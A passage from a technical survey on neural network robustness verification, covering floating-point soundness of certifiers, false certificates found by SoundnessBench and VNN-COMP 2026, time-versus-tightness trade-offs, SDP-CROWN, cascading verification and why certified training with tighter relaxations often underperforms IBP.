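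$$\text{deployed margin} \ \ge\ m^* - \delta \ >\ s - \eta - \delta.$$

If $s$ is at least $\eta + \delta$, the certificate also holds for the deployed network. A perfectly tight bound has $s = 0$, so it doesn't provide this protection.

In the four-input example, the true minimum is $b - 0.5$. IBP has a slack of 0.5, the triangle relaxation has a slack of 0.25, and an exact search has none. If the rounding error $\eta$ is one millionth, the exact search could certify an input with $b = 0.4999995$, whose true margin is slightly negative. The triangle relaxation certifies inputs only once $b$ reaches about 0.75, and IBP only once $b$ reaches about 1, so rounding of this size cannot make either certify a non-robust input.

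A tighter relaxation can therefore add false certificates when arithmetic is inexact, but only for inputs whose true margin is within about $\eta + \delta$ of zero. There is little evidence for this argument. Szász and colleagues suggest that some verifiers passed the middle case because their intervals were wider, but they did not test this and mention the order of operations as another possible reason.

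The results for DeepPoly and RefinePoly come closer to measuring the effect of slack. RefinePoly starts from DeepPoly's bounds and tightens them with an optimisation solver. On the network that exploits solver errors, DeepPoly certified nothing and RefinePoly issued false certificates. The tighter tool did worse, probably because its solver made larger numerical errors (a larger $\eta$), so the results don't isolate the effect of slack.

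A loose relaxation is a poor safeguard against false certificates. Its slack varies between inputs and can be zero, as when CROWN's bound on a single ReLU is exact. It also fails to certify many inputs whose margins are far larger than any rounding error. A certifier can get the same protection by issuing a certificate only when the reported bound exceeds a threshold $\tau = \eta + \delta$. With $\eta$ and $\delta$ both one millionth, an exact search with this rule certifies every input with $b$ above 0.500003, while IBP still needs $b$ to be above about 1.

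### Planted counterexamples and the bugs they exposed

Bugs can cause much larger errors than rounding, and they are hard to notice. When one verifier certifies an input for which no other verifier finds a proof or a counterexample, nobody knows whether that verifier is better than the others or wrong. In the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, Marabou reported proving every instance of a benchmark of small vision transformers. No participant found a counterexample, but Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound.

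*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by planting counterexamples in advance. Its 26 small networks, trained on random synthetic data, include fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. Each network comes with ten inputs that have a planted counterexample and ten without one, so developers cannot assume every input is non-robust.

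The training had two conflicting goals. One part of the loss made the network misclassify each planted point, but only by a small margin. The other was adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network and teaches it to classify the resulting inputs correctly. Each network kept training against the perturbations from the latest 300 rounds so that fixing one weakness didn't reopen another. The misclassified regions that remained were tiny. On two networks with perturbation radii of 0.5 and 0.2, the planted points were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073, respectively, from a correctly classified input.

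Zhou and colleagues then ran much stronger attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted input on which an attack succeeded. This left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, and any certificate for one of those inputs is false.

They tested four verifiers, some in several versions. The false certificates were concentrated in a few types of network:

| Verifier | Networks with false certificates | False certificates |
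|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN, splitting on neurons | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| αβ-CROWN, splitting on inputs | The same two | 7 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | The same two | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | The same two | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | None | 0 |
| PyRAT | None | 0 |

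The average-pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its mean. The library always moved the window by its own width, so when a network used a different step, it silently computed bounds for the wrong operation. The relaxed set then no longer contained the true set. The developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how their program works with Gurobi, a commercial solver, but have not found the cause.

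αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced the same false certificates because they shared a library. Agreement between tools that share code is weak evidence that a certificate is correct.

A clean result on SoundnessBench is also limited evidence of soundness, because a verifier can pass by certifying almost nothing. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false certificates, but neither supports the benchmark's vision transformers, so they could not be tested on those models.

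### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP's scoring discourages guessing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 93.75%.

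When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the perturbation set, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the enlarged one, and both could count as correct.

In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the allowed set and ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted and could be used to penalise tools that had claimed a proof. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but other tools could not be penalised for it. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also uses floating point, so results very close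 to the boundary may still depend on numerical details. In effect, the organisers test proofs that are mostly about networks computed in exact arithmetic against one deployed version.

The main track had 3,373 instances and 13 tools, eight of which gave at least one incorrect result. The published count of incorrect results includes both false certificates and claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample.

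| Tool | Incorrect results | Where | Reported or likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 in sentence classification, the rest spread widely | A bug that produced invalid counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in sentence classification, 8 in a version of SoundnessBench | None given |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in sentence classification | None given |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic formulas encoded as networks | None given |
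| ACT | 10 | 7 in distribution shift, 3 in aircraft collision avoidance | None given; at least two were false claims of a violation |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation | Probably its sampling method, which is unsound by design |
| CORA | 1 | Logic formulas encoded as networks | None given |
| αβ-CROWN | 1 | A version of SoundnessBench | None given |

Agate's developer says a last-minute bug contributed to the tool's poor result. Agate received no credit for any counterexample in the main track, which suggests that most of its 955 errors were invalid counterexamples rather than false certificates. In at least two of the cases where ACT was penalised, other tools had proved the property, so ACT had raised a false alarm.

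Vibecheck, which came second overall, had no incorrect results, although its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

A tool can still avoid a penalty for a false certificate if nobody finds a counterexample. SobolBox estimates a network's output range by sampling inputs and searching for extreme values. It may miss the true extremes, so its estimate can be too narrow and doesn't prove anything. The competition credited it with 204 proofs. Sound tools proved many of the same properties, so those answers were right, but the score doesn't show that SobolBox reached them by a valid proof.

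The vision-transformer benchmark from 2023 raises the same difficulty. In 2026, ACT claimed to prove all 200 instances and received no penalty, while αβ-CROWN came next with 123. The benchmark's designers had removed instances on which attacks succeeded, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The lack of a penalty is therefore weak evidence that ACT is right about the 77 instances αβ-CROWN did not prove, though ACT may have a better method for these networks.

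### Remedies and their cost

Outward rounding protects against errors in the certifier's own arithmetic, but it requires two rounded results for each operation and gives slightly looser bounds. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for CPUs, not for the GPUs that large networks often need for speed.

To cover the deployed network as well, Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations in its environment and having the certifier follow that order exactly. This limits some of the reordering that makes parallel hardware fast, and a software update could invalidate the certificate.

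A required positive margin can cover every order at once, provided the precision is known. By a standard result in numerical analysis, if each addition has a relative error of at most $u$, the computed sum of $n$ numbers differs from the exact sum by at most about

$$(n - 1)\, u \sum_i |x_i|,$$

whatever the order. In single precision, $u$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the allowance is about 0.006.

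Later layers can magnify this error. If the absolute weights entering each neuron add up to at most 10 in each of four further layers, an error of 0.006 can grow to 60 in the worst case, which is more than most margins. Real errors are usually far smaller, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. Double precision reduces the worst-case error from 60 to about 0.0000001 but slows computation. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. Its rounding errors are also bounded, but converting a network to it changes the network, so the certifier has to analyse the converted version.

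None of these measures fixes bugs in the code. To address those, developers could write a certifier with a machine-checked proof that its code implements a sound method. Attempting such a proof would have exposed the pooling error, because the proof would have failed at the false assumption about the window's step. The developers would have to prove each type of layer correct and update the proofs whenever they changed the code, which is a lot of work for tools that change every year.

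Proof checking leaves the fast certifier as it is and verifies each result separately. In the four-input example, every slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and the best slope is 0.25. Suppose rounding makes the solver return 0.2501. For $b = 0.9$, a small program using exact fractions can compute the bound for this slope as 0.1497, which is slightly below the best bound of 0.15 but still a valid proof. The solver can be inaccurate or even faulty, because only the checker has to be correct.

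For branch and bound, the checker must repeat this for every part and confirm that the parts cover the whole perturbation set, so long searches produce long proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing verifiers each work with one base verifier and cannot check most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from every competitor as a longer-term goal. A checked proof would still be about the network in exact arithmetic, so the deployed network would also need a fixed order of operations or an allowance for its rounding.

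## What tightness costs under a time limit

With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, a tighter sound relaxation certifies every input that a looser one does. In practice, certifiers stop after a fixed time, and tighter relaxations usually take longer to solve. Let $t_i(x)$ be the time method $i$ takes to compute its bound $L_i(x)$ for input $x$. If the method keeps improving its bound, let $t_i(x)$ be the time at which the bound first becomes positive. Under a limit of $T$ seconds per input, the method's certified accuracy is

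$$C_i(T) = \text{share of test inputs with } L_i(x) > 0 \text{ and } t_i(x) \le T.$$

A longer limit can only add inputs to this share. If method 1 is tighter than method 2, $C_1(T)$ is at least $C_2(T)$ once $T$ is long enough, but it can be lower, or even zero, when $T$ is short.

In the four-input example, IBP certifies one input and the triangle relaxation certifies two. Suppose IBP took 0.1 seconds per input and the triangle relaxation took 30 seconds, as they might on a much larger network.

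| Limit per input | IBP | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | 25% | 50% |

The tighter method certifies fewer inputs than the looser one under the short time limit and more under the long one, although the network and its exact robust accuracy stay the same. The short limit makes the tighter method miss robust inputs, but it never produces a false certificate.

VNN-COMP scores verifiers in the same way. Ladner and colleagues report that each problem has its own time limit and that a fast answer earns no bonus. The limits in one benchmark may total at most six hours, so its designers can set six problems of an hour each or 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each, and that choice could change which tool wins.

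### Where the time goes

IBP makes one pass through the network with two numbers per neuron, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. CROWN repeats its backward substitution for every layer whose intermediate bounds it needs. α-CROWN repeats this calculation at each step of its search for better slopes, and a search can take hundreds of steps.

The triangle relaxation requires solving a linear program for each bound. Wang and colleagues note that linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors, while CROWN runs well on them and can be orders of magnitude faster. Many certifiers therefore compute intermediate bounds with a faster method and solve linear programs only for the final margin.

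A semidefinite program uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of neurons. The solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so a network with twice as many neurons takes about eight times as long. On MNIST networks with only 500 hidden neurons, Maleki and Adibi needed about 35 minutes on a six-core processor for each of an image's nine rival classes.

### Semidefinite tightness at a lower cost

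In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to get some of the tightness of semidefinite programming with little more computation than CROWN. They considered $\ell_2$ perturbations, where the straight-line distance $\|x - x_0\|_2$ is at most $\rho$. An attacker who changes one pixel a lot therefore has less room to change the others.

CROWN draws its lines without using this restriction. It encloses the ball in a box, whose corners are $\sqrt{n}\,\rho$ from the centre for an input with $n$ coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as the largest perturbation the attacker can make.

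The effect already appears with two inputs. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in the disc of radius 1 around zero, and let the margin be

$$m = 1.5 - \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2).$$

The true minimum is $1.5 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.086$, at $x_1 = x_2 \approx 0.707$. Each input ranges over $[-1, 1]$, so CROWN uses the upper line $\tfrac12(x_i + 1)$ for each ReLU and gets

$$m \ge 0.5 - \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2).$$

The right-hand side falls to about $-0.207$ over the disc, so CROWN does not certify the input. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but recalculates the constant for the disc. Since $\max(0, x_i) - \tfrac12 x_i = \tfrac12|x_i|$, the best constant is the minimum of $1.5 - \tfrac12(|x_1| + |x_2|)$ over the disc, which is about 0.793. The bound rises to $0.793 - 0.707 = 0.086$, the exact minimum.

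In general, SDP-CROWN gets the constant from the dual of a small semidefinite program. This adds one adjustable number per layer, and any positive value gives a valid bound. For one layer and a ball centred on zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that the new constant can be closer to zero by a factor of up to $\sqrt{n}$. Deeper networks also need a ball around the values in each hidden layer. SDP-CROWN can get the radius of that ball by multiplying together the most that each layer up to that point can stretch a vector, but this radius may be very loose.

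The experiments used 200 images per network. The large network has 65,546 neurons and a perturbation radius of 8/255. The small one has 994 neurons and a radius of 1. Both neuron counts include the inputs.

| Method | Small MNIST network | Time per image | Large CIFAR-10 network | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Lipschitz bound | 29% | 0.02 s in total | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| α-CROWN | 1.5% | 1.2 s | 2.5% | 47 s |
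| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 s | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Triangle with linear programs | 9% | 75 s | Too slow | – |
| GCP-CROWN | 41% | 173 s | 6% | 286 s |
| β-CROWN | 36% | 302 s | 5% | 289 s |
| Full semidefinite program | 53% | about 18 min | Too slow | – |
| Attack accuracy | 54% | – | 72.5% | – |

The naive Lipschitz bound multiplies the stretching factors of all the layers to bound how fast the margin can change. It certified 47.5% of the images on the large network, and computing the factors took 1.2 seconds, once for the whole network. β-CROWN, the slower of the two bound-propagation baselines, certified only 5%. α-CROWN, which doesn't branch, was faster than SDP-CROWN but certified only 2.5%.

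β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds, and its average of 289 suggests that it timed out on most images. Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, its search is complete, so it would certify at least the 63.5% that SDP-CROWN did.

On the small network, the best method depends on the time available. Among the methods that took a few seconds, SDP-CROWN leads. At about three minutes, the leader is GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to branch and bound. The full semidefinite program nearly reaches attack accuracy in 18 minutes. These times are averages, not limits, so the points at which the best method changes are approximate.

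Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to be close to 1-Lipschitz, meaning the output never changes by more than the input does. This keeps the stretching factors small, which helps both SDP-CROWN and the naive Lipschitz bound. The advantage might disappear on networks trained normally. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with β-CROWN certifying more images than a semidefinite method in about a thousandth of the time.

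### A few tight bounds or many loose ones

Branch and bound can make up for a loose bound by splitting the problem more often. Suppose a cheap method takes 0.01 seconds per part, a tighter one takes 1 second, and the limit is 300 seconds. The cheap method can bound 30,000 parts and the tighter one 300. If every branch has the same depth, a search with $d$ levels of splits has

$$2^{d+1} - 1$$

parts. The cheap method can therefore finish a search 13 levels deep, while the tighter one can finish only seven levels. On a problem that takes the cheap method all 13 levels, the tighter bound has to save at least six levels to finish within the limit. In general, a bound that takes $c$ times as long has to save about $\log_2 c$ levels to break even.

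Graphics processors increase the faster method's advantage because they can bound many parts at once. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. β-CROWN can match the triangle relaxation's bound, so most of the speedup comes from calculating nearly the same bound with less computation. The result therefore doesn't show that a looser relaxation is better.

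Shmuel and Katz provide more direct evidence that extra tightness can be a poor use of time. They compared three ways of computing the first set of bounds in the Marabou verifier: DeepPoly alone, DeepPoly with joint constraints on a few chosen neurons, and DeepPoly with joint constraints on nearly all unstable neurons. After the first split, all three versions used DeepPoly, because recomputing joint constraints for every part would have taken too long. Each problem had a time limit of almost four hours and counted as solved if Marabou found a proof or a counterexample.

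| Network | Problems | DeepPoly | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
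| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs, where an ordinary ReLU is flat. Adding joint constraints to nearly all neurons cannot loosen the initial bounds, but on the first four networks it reduced the number of solved problems from 174 to 40.

The result is reversed for the network with multiplication and softmax. The version with the most joint constraints solved all 36 problems, averaging 6,485 seconds, while the partial version solved 29, averaging 54 seconds. With a ten-minute limit, the partial version would probably have solved more.

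The partial method tries to spend the extra time where it will tighten the bounds most. It scores unstable neurons by how much their relaxation is likely to loosen the output bounds, using a rule adapted from those that choose which neuron to split. It then picks two or three neurons from one layer. For $d$ neurons, it considers constraints with coefficients of $-1$, 0 or 1 that involve at least two of them, which gives

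$$3^d - 2d - 1$$

combinations: 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. To tighten a constraint, the method bounds it separately for each combination of active and inactive neurons and keeps the weakest result, which holds in every case.

In a small example from Shmuel and Katz, the goal is to prove that a network's output is never negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of $-0.15$. Eight joint constraints on two neurons raise it to 0.1, which completes the proof. Applying joint constraints to all four unstable neurons takes 12 constraints and gives the same bound.

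DeepPoly alone was often faster on easy problems, which didn't need the extra bounds. Shmuel and Katz used their own implementation of full multi-neuron relaxation and didn't test PRIMA or β-CROWN. Ferrari and colleagues gained certified accuracy by using multi-neuron constraints inside branch and bound, so a faster implementation can make the extra tightness worthwhile.

### Cheap methods first

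A certifier can also vary the tightness for each input. Maleki and Adibi's Cascading Robustness Verification does this by trying its methods in order, from least to most computation, until one succeeds.

They prove that the cascade certifies at least as many inputs as whichever of its methods certifies the most on its own, which need not be the last. On one network at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the linear method and the cascade each certified 78% of the images, while the semidefinite method, which sometimes failed to converge, certified 22%.

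The theorem holds only if all the methods are sound, they work on the same network and perturbation set, and each has as much time in the cascade as it would have alone. The last condition may not be met if all the methods share one time limit.

A shared limit of exactly 30 seconds would break the guarantee, because IBP takes 0.1 seconds and the triangle relaxation takes 30. The triangle relaxation alone would just finish and certify two of the four inputs. In the cascade, it would have only 29.9 seconds left, so the cascade would certify only the one input that IBP certifies. The cascade does match the better method at both limits in the earlier table, certifying one input at 10 seconds and two at 60.

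If the cheap method takes $t_1$ per input and certifies a share $p$, and the expensive method takes $t_2$, the average time is

$$t_1 + (1 - p)\,t_2.$$

The cascade saves time when $p$ is greater than $t_1/t_2$. In the four-input example, it reduces the average from 30 seconds to 22.6.

Maleki and Adibi report results for two MNIST networks at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. On the network trained with a semidefinite method, the linear method certified 42% of the images, and the cascade reduced the average time per image by 42%, from 329 minutes to 191. On the network trained with the linear method, both figures were 82%. The cascade certified 88% of the images on both networks, the same as the semidefinite method alone. The time reductions match the percentages certified by the linear method because the reported times exclude the linear method's own running time.

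The saving of up to about 90% comes from the second network and a further shortcut, which replaces the full semidefinite program with looser versions that omit some constraints. The reported times are for a variant that never runs the full program, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it certifies as much as the full program would. It certified as many images as the ordinary cascade at all four radii tested.

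These savings appear to be calculated from the formula rather than timed. At every radius, the two networks have the same listed semidefinite time, and multiplying it by the share of images the linear method left uncertified gives the reported average for the ordinary cascade. In a real run, the remaining images might be harder than average and take longer.

Adding more stages can also waste time. On the first network at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a cascade that added the semidefinite constraints in three steps was 13.5% slower than the full program alone, because most images had to go through all three versions.

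Inputs that no method can certify take the most time, since they go through every stage. Running an attack first would remove many of them. On that same network and radius, the attack succeeded on 58% of the images and the linear method certified 14%. The semidefinite method would then run on only the remaining 28%, instead of 86%.

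## Why training with tighter relaxations can lower certified accuracy

A tighter relaxation is guaranteed to certify at least as many inputs as a looser one when both are applied to the same network. In certified training, the relaxation is part of the loss, so a different relaxation leads to different weights and the guarantee no longer applies. At large perturbation radii, networks trained with tight relaxations usually reach lower certified accuracy than networks trained with IBP, the loosest relaxation in common use.

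### How certified training works

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss computed from the scores on unperturbed images. Certified training uses worst-case scores instead. For an image with correct class $y$, let $L_k$ be the relaxation's lower bound on the margin over rival class $k$. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute $L_k$ for every rival class and every image in a small batch.
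2. Put the bounds into the cross-entropy loss, $\log\big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-L_k}\big)$, which is small only if every $L_k$ is well above zero.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, through all the bounding formulas, including those for the intermediate bounds.
4. Move the weights a small distance against the gradient.

With a single rival class, a bound of $-0.5$ gives a loss of 0.97 and a bound of $0.5$ gives 0.47. If the relaxation is sound, $L_k$ never exceeds the true minimum margin, so the loss is at least the true worst-case loss. To keep training stable, researchers usually begin with ordinary training and raise $\varepsilon$ gradually from zero.

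Certified training can greatly increase certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues trained a small convolutional MNIST network on adversarial examples, and at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the best of five relaxations certified 11.9% of the test images. After certified training, the same architecture reached at least 69.8% with every relaxation.

### The paradox and its numbers

Jovanović and colleagues compared the relaxations by training a separate network with each one and certifying it with the relaxation used to train it. They used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST and FashionMNIST (clothing images) and $8/255$ for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

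| Relaxation | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | FashionMNIST, convolutional | FashionMNIST, fully connected | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 83.7 | 57.0 | 47.1 | 39.6 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 75.4 | 70.5 | 40.0 | 41.1 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| CROWN | 70.2 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 30.2 | 23.4 | Out of memory |
| DeepZ | 69.8 | 64.2 | 34.0 | 35.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |

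IBP has the highest figure in every column but one, where CROWN-IBP leads by 0.7 points. Several groups had noticed this pattern before, and Jovanović and colleagues call it the paradox of certified training.

Chance cannot explain the larger gaps. The 86.8% for IBP is the best of ten runs, but their mean was 86.1% and the worst was 85.0%. The other relaxations had one run each, so the three-point gap to hBox is less certain. With half the learning rate, IBP reached 86.6% and hBox 85.9% on the convolutional network. With a tenth of the training data, hBox did better than IBP, at 81.8% against 80.7%. On the fully connected network, doubling the learning rate cut IBP's result to 61.1%, about level with CROWN and DeepZ and well below CROWN-IBP's 70.3%. Jovanović and colleagues describe the order as fairly consistent across settings, which fits the convolutional network better than the fully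 connected one.

The paradox also mostly disappears at small radii. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fully connected MNIST network reached 92.5% certified accuracy when trained with DeepZ, 91.6% with CROWN and 89.5% with IBP.

Low certified accuracy can mean that a network is less robust or only that its robustness is harder to prove. On the convolutional MNIST network, attack accuracy was 89.7% after IBP training and 87.0% after DeepZ training. That gap is under three points, while the gap in certified accuracy was 17. The DeepZ-trained network may therefore have been robust on many images for which this was not proved. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, largely removed this ambiguity by running the same branch-and-bound verifier on every network. On a smaller MNIST network at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it certified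 77.23% of the images after IBP training and 66.69% after CROWN training. Attack accuracies were almost the same, at 77.27% and 66.70%, so the CROWN-trained network really was less robust.

### Better weights exist, but training misses them

Let $C(\theta, R)$ be the certified accuracy of a network with weights $\theta$ under relaxation $R$. Suppose $R_1$ is tighter than $R_2$ for all weights, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights that maximise certified accuracy under $R_1$ and $R_2$. Then

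$$\max_\theta C(\theta, R_2) = C(\theta_2, R_2) \le C(\theta_2, R_1) \le C(\theta_1, R_1) = \max_\theta C(\theta, R_1).$$

The first inequality is the containment result applied to the network with weights $\theta_2$. The second holds because no weights do better than $\theta_1$ under $R_1$. Together they give Theorem 1 of Jovanović and colleagues. If the optimiser always found the best weights, training with the tighter relaxation would do at least as well as training with the looser one.

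Training with a tighter relaxation can lower certified accuracy because gradient descent may stop at poor weights, and because even the lowest possible training loss would not guarantee the highest certified accuracy on test images.

hBox is provably tighter than IBP, and it certified 86.8% of the test images on the network trained with IBP. On the network trained with hBox, it certified only 83.7%, so training with hBox did not reach weights that hBox was able to certify better. The theorem doesn't cover comparisons of CROWN or DeepZ with IBP, because neither is nested with IBP.

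Training also fits a network to the relaxation it was trained with. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, IBP certified none of the test images on the convolutional network trained with CROWN, and 0.4% on the one trained with DeepZ. The CROWN and DeepZ columns appear to be swapped in the published table of these results, because CROWN's result on the CROWN-trained network, 70.2%, is listed under DeepZ. CROWN therefore probably certified 46.7% on the IBP-trained network, and DeepZ 12.4%.

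### Jumps in the loss

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the slope gives no warning of a sudden jump nearby. Jovanović and colleagues show how CROWN produces such jumps with a network of three layers, counting the ReLU as a layer. The input $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, the only adjustable parameter is $w$, and the output is

$$\max(0, x + w) + 1.$$

The neuron's input ranges over $[w - 1, w + 1]$. For $w$ between $-1$ and 0, CROWN uses slope 0 and gives a lower bound of 1 on the output. For $w$ between 0 and 1, it uses slope 1 and gives a lower bound of $w$. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ rises past zero, although the true minimum stays at 1.

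To see what this does to training, suppose $w$ also affects the rest of the network and adds $w - 2w^2$ to the output, which is the margin we want to raise. CROWN's bound is then

$$1 + w - 2w^2 \ \text{ for } -1 \le w \le 0, \qquad 2w - 2w^2 \ \text{ for } 0 < w \le 1.$$

Gradient ascent from $w = -0.2$ with step size 0.1 first moves $w$ to $-0.02$, which raises the bound from 0.72 to 0.98. The second step moves $w$ to 0.088, past the jump, and the bound falls to 0.16. The gradient is still positive there, so $w$ keeps increasing and settles at 0.5, where the bound is 0.5. IBP's bound is $1 + w - 2w^2$ on the whole range, which is exact in this example, and the same procedure raises it to 1.125 at $w = 0.25$.

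hBox has jumps of its own. When two neurons both compute $\max(0, x + w)$, their difference is always zero. While they are unstable, hBox bounds each separately, and its lower bound on the difference is $-1 - w$. At $w = 1$ both become active, hBox keeps their exact equations, and the bound jumps from $-2$ to 0.

IBP and DeepZ have no such jumps. IBP computes its bounds with sums, products and ReLUs, which are all continuous. DeepZ's two parallel lines merge into $z = \hat z$ as the lower limit $l$ approaches zero, and into $z = 0$ as the upper limit $u$ approaches zero, so the relaxation changes continuously when a neuron becomes stable.

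### Sensitivity to the weights

DeepZ trains poorly even though its loss is continuous. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to DeepZ's bounds being complicated functions of the weights, with many places where gradient descent can get stuck. They call this property sensitivity.

The one-neuron network already shows some of this. DeepZ's slope is $\lambda = (w + 1)/2$, and its lower bound on $\max(0, x + w) + 1$ is

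$$1 + \lambda(w - 1) = \tfrac12(1 + w^2).$$

IBP's bound is 1 for every $w$ between $-1$ and 1. DeepZ's bound is lowest at $w = 0$, where it equals 0.5, and curves upward on either side, so gradient ascent moves $w$ left or right depending on where it starts.

In deeper networks these expressions grow quickly. The slope $\lambda = u/(u - l)$ is a fraction whose top and bottom both depend on the weights. Each layer adds up many such fractions, and putting them over a common denominator multiplies the denominators together. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first-layer weights by a distance $\delta$ along the gradient, write the final bound as a ratio of polynomials in $\delta$, and define sensitivity as the highest power that can appear. For IBP and hBox it is 1 at any depth, so their bounds are made up of straight pieces. IBP's pieces always join, while hBox's can be separated by jumps.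 For DeepZ and CROWN, with $M$ neurons in each layer and $B + 1$ hidden layers, it can reach

$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}.$$

Two hidden layers of 100 neurons give 60,000. For CROWN-IBP the figure is 20,100, because its intermediate bounds come from IBP and stay simple.

These powers are upper limits, and a polynomial of very high degree can still be almost straight over the range that matters. There is little direct evidence that sensitivity traps gradient descent. Jovanović and colleagues plot one small random network on which training with DeepZ stops at a poor local maximum while IBP reaches a better value, but they picked it from many samples because it illustrated the problem best.

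The jumps are better documented. When the first-layer weights of a normally trained MNIST network were moved along the gradient, CROWN's bound jumped most often. The hBox loss jumped most at the start of certified training, while many neurons were changing between stable and unstable. Networks trained to the end with CROWN or hBox had few jumps, yet their certified accuracy was low. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the damage happened earlier in training.

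### Separating jumps from looseness

The comparison of five relaxations does not isolate the cause, because IBP is both the loosest and the only one with neither jumps nor high sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues therefore loosened IBP in several ways. One version widens every interval by a fixed amount $\omega$ at both ends before each ReLU, which keeps the loss continuous. Other versions widen each end by an amount between 0 and $\omega$ that jumps as the bounds change. The setting $F$ controls how often it jumps. These versions are about equally tight, and all are tighter than the continuous one. The table shows average certified accuracy over four runs on the convolutional MNIST network.

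| Widening $\omega$ | Continuous | Few jumps ($F = 1$) | $F = 10$ | $F = 100$ | Many jumps ($F = 1000$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 79.9 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 75.6 | 68.0 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 32.7 | 20.1 | 11.3 |

A figure of 11.3% means that training collapsed. In the continuous column, certified accuracy falls steadily as the bounds get looser, so tightness helps when continuity stays the same. At $\omega = 1$, going from few jumps to many lowers certified accuracy by about 25 points at similar tightness. Yet the version with few jumps beats the continuous one in every row, because its extra tightness outweighs the harm from the jumps. This experiment is the most direct evidence that jumps harm training, although its jumps are artificial and CROWN's may follow another pattern.

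The tight relaxations proved difficult to repair. Always using slope 1 for CROWN's lower line removes the switch between slopes, but creates a jump where a neuron becomes inactive, because the line changes from $\hat z$ to 0. Keeping the line $z \ge \hat z$ for inactive neurons removes that jump, but ignores that their output is exactly zero, so the bounds become very loose. Jovanović and colleagues generated the sound combinations of simple upper and lower lines, dropped those that were worse in every respect, and added versions that blend the slopes gradually, but none of these relaxations trained better than IBP.

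A training schedule that starts with the CROWN-IBP loss and shifts gradually to the IBP loss worked better. Compared with IBP alone, it raised certified accuracy from 74.0% to 77.9% on the fully connected MNIST network and from 29.0% to 30.3% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it by 0.2 points on the convolutional MNIST network.

### Smoothing the loss as a test

If jumps and local optima are the problem, removing them should let the tighter relaxation win. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at weights $\theta$ with its average over random changes to the weights:

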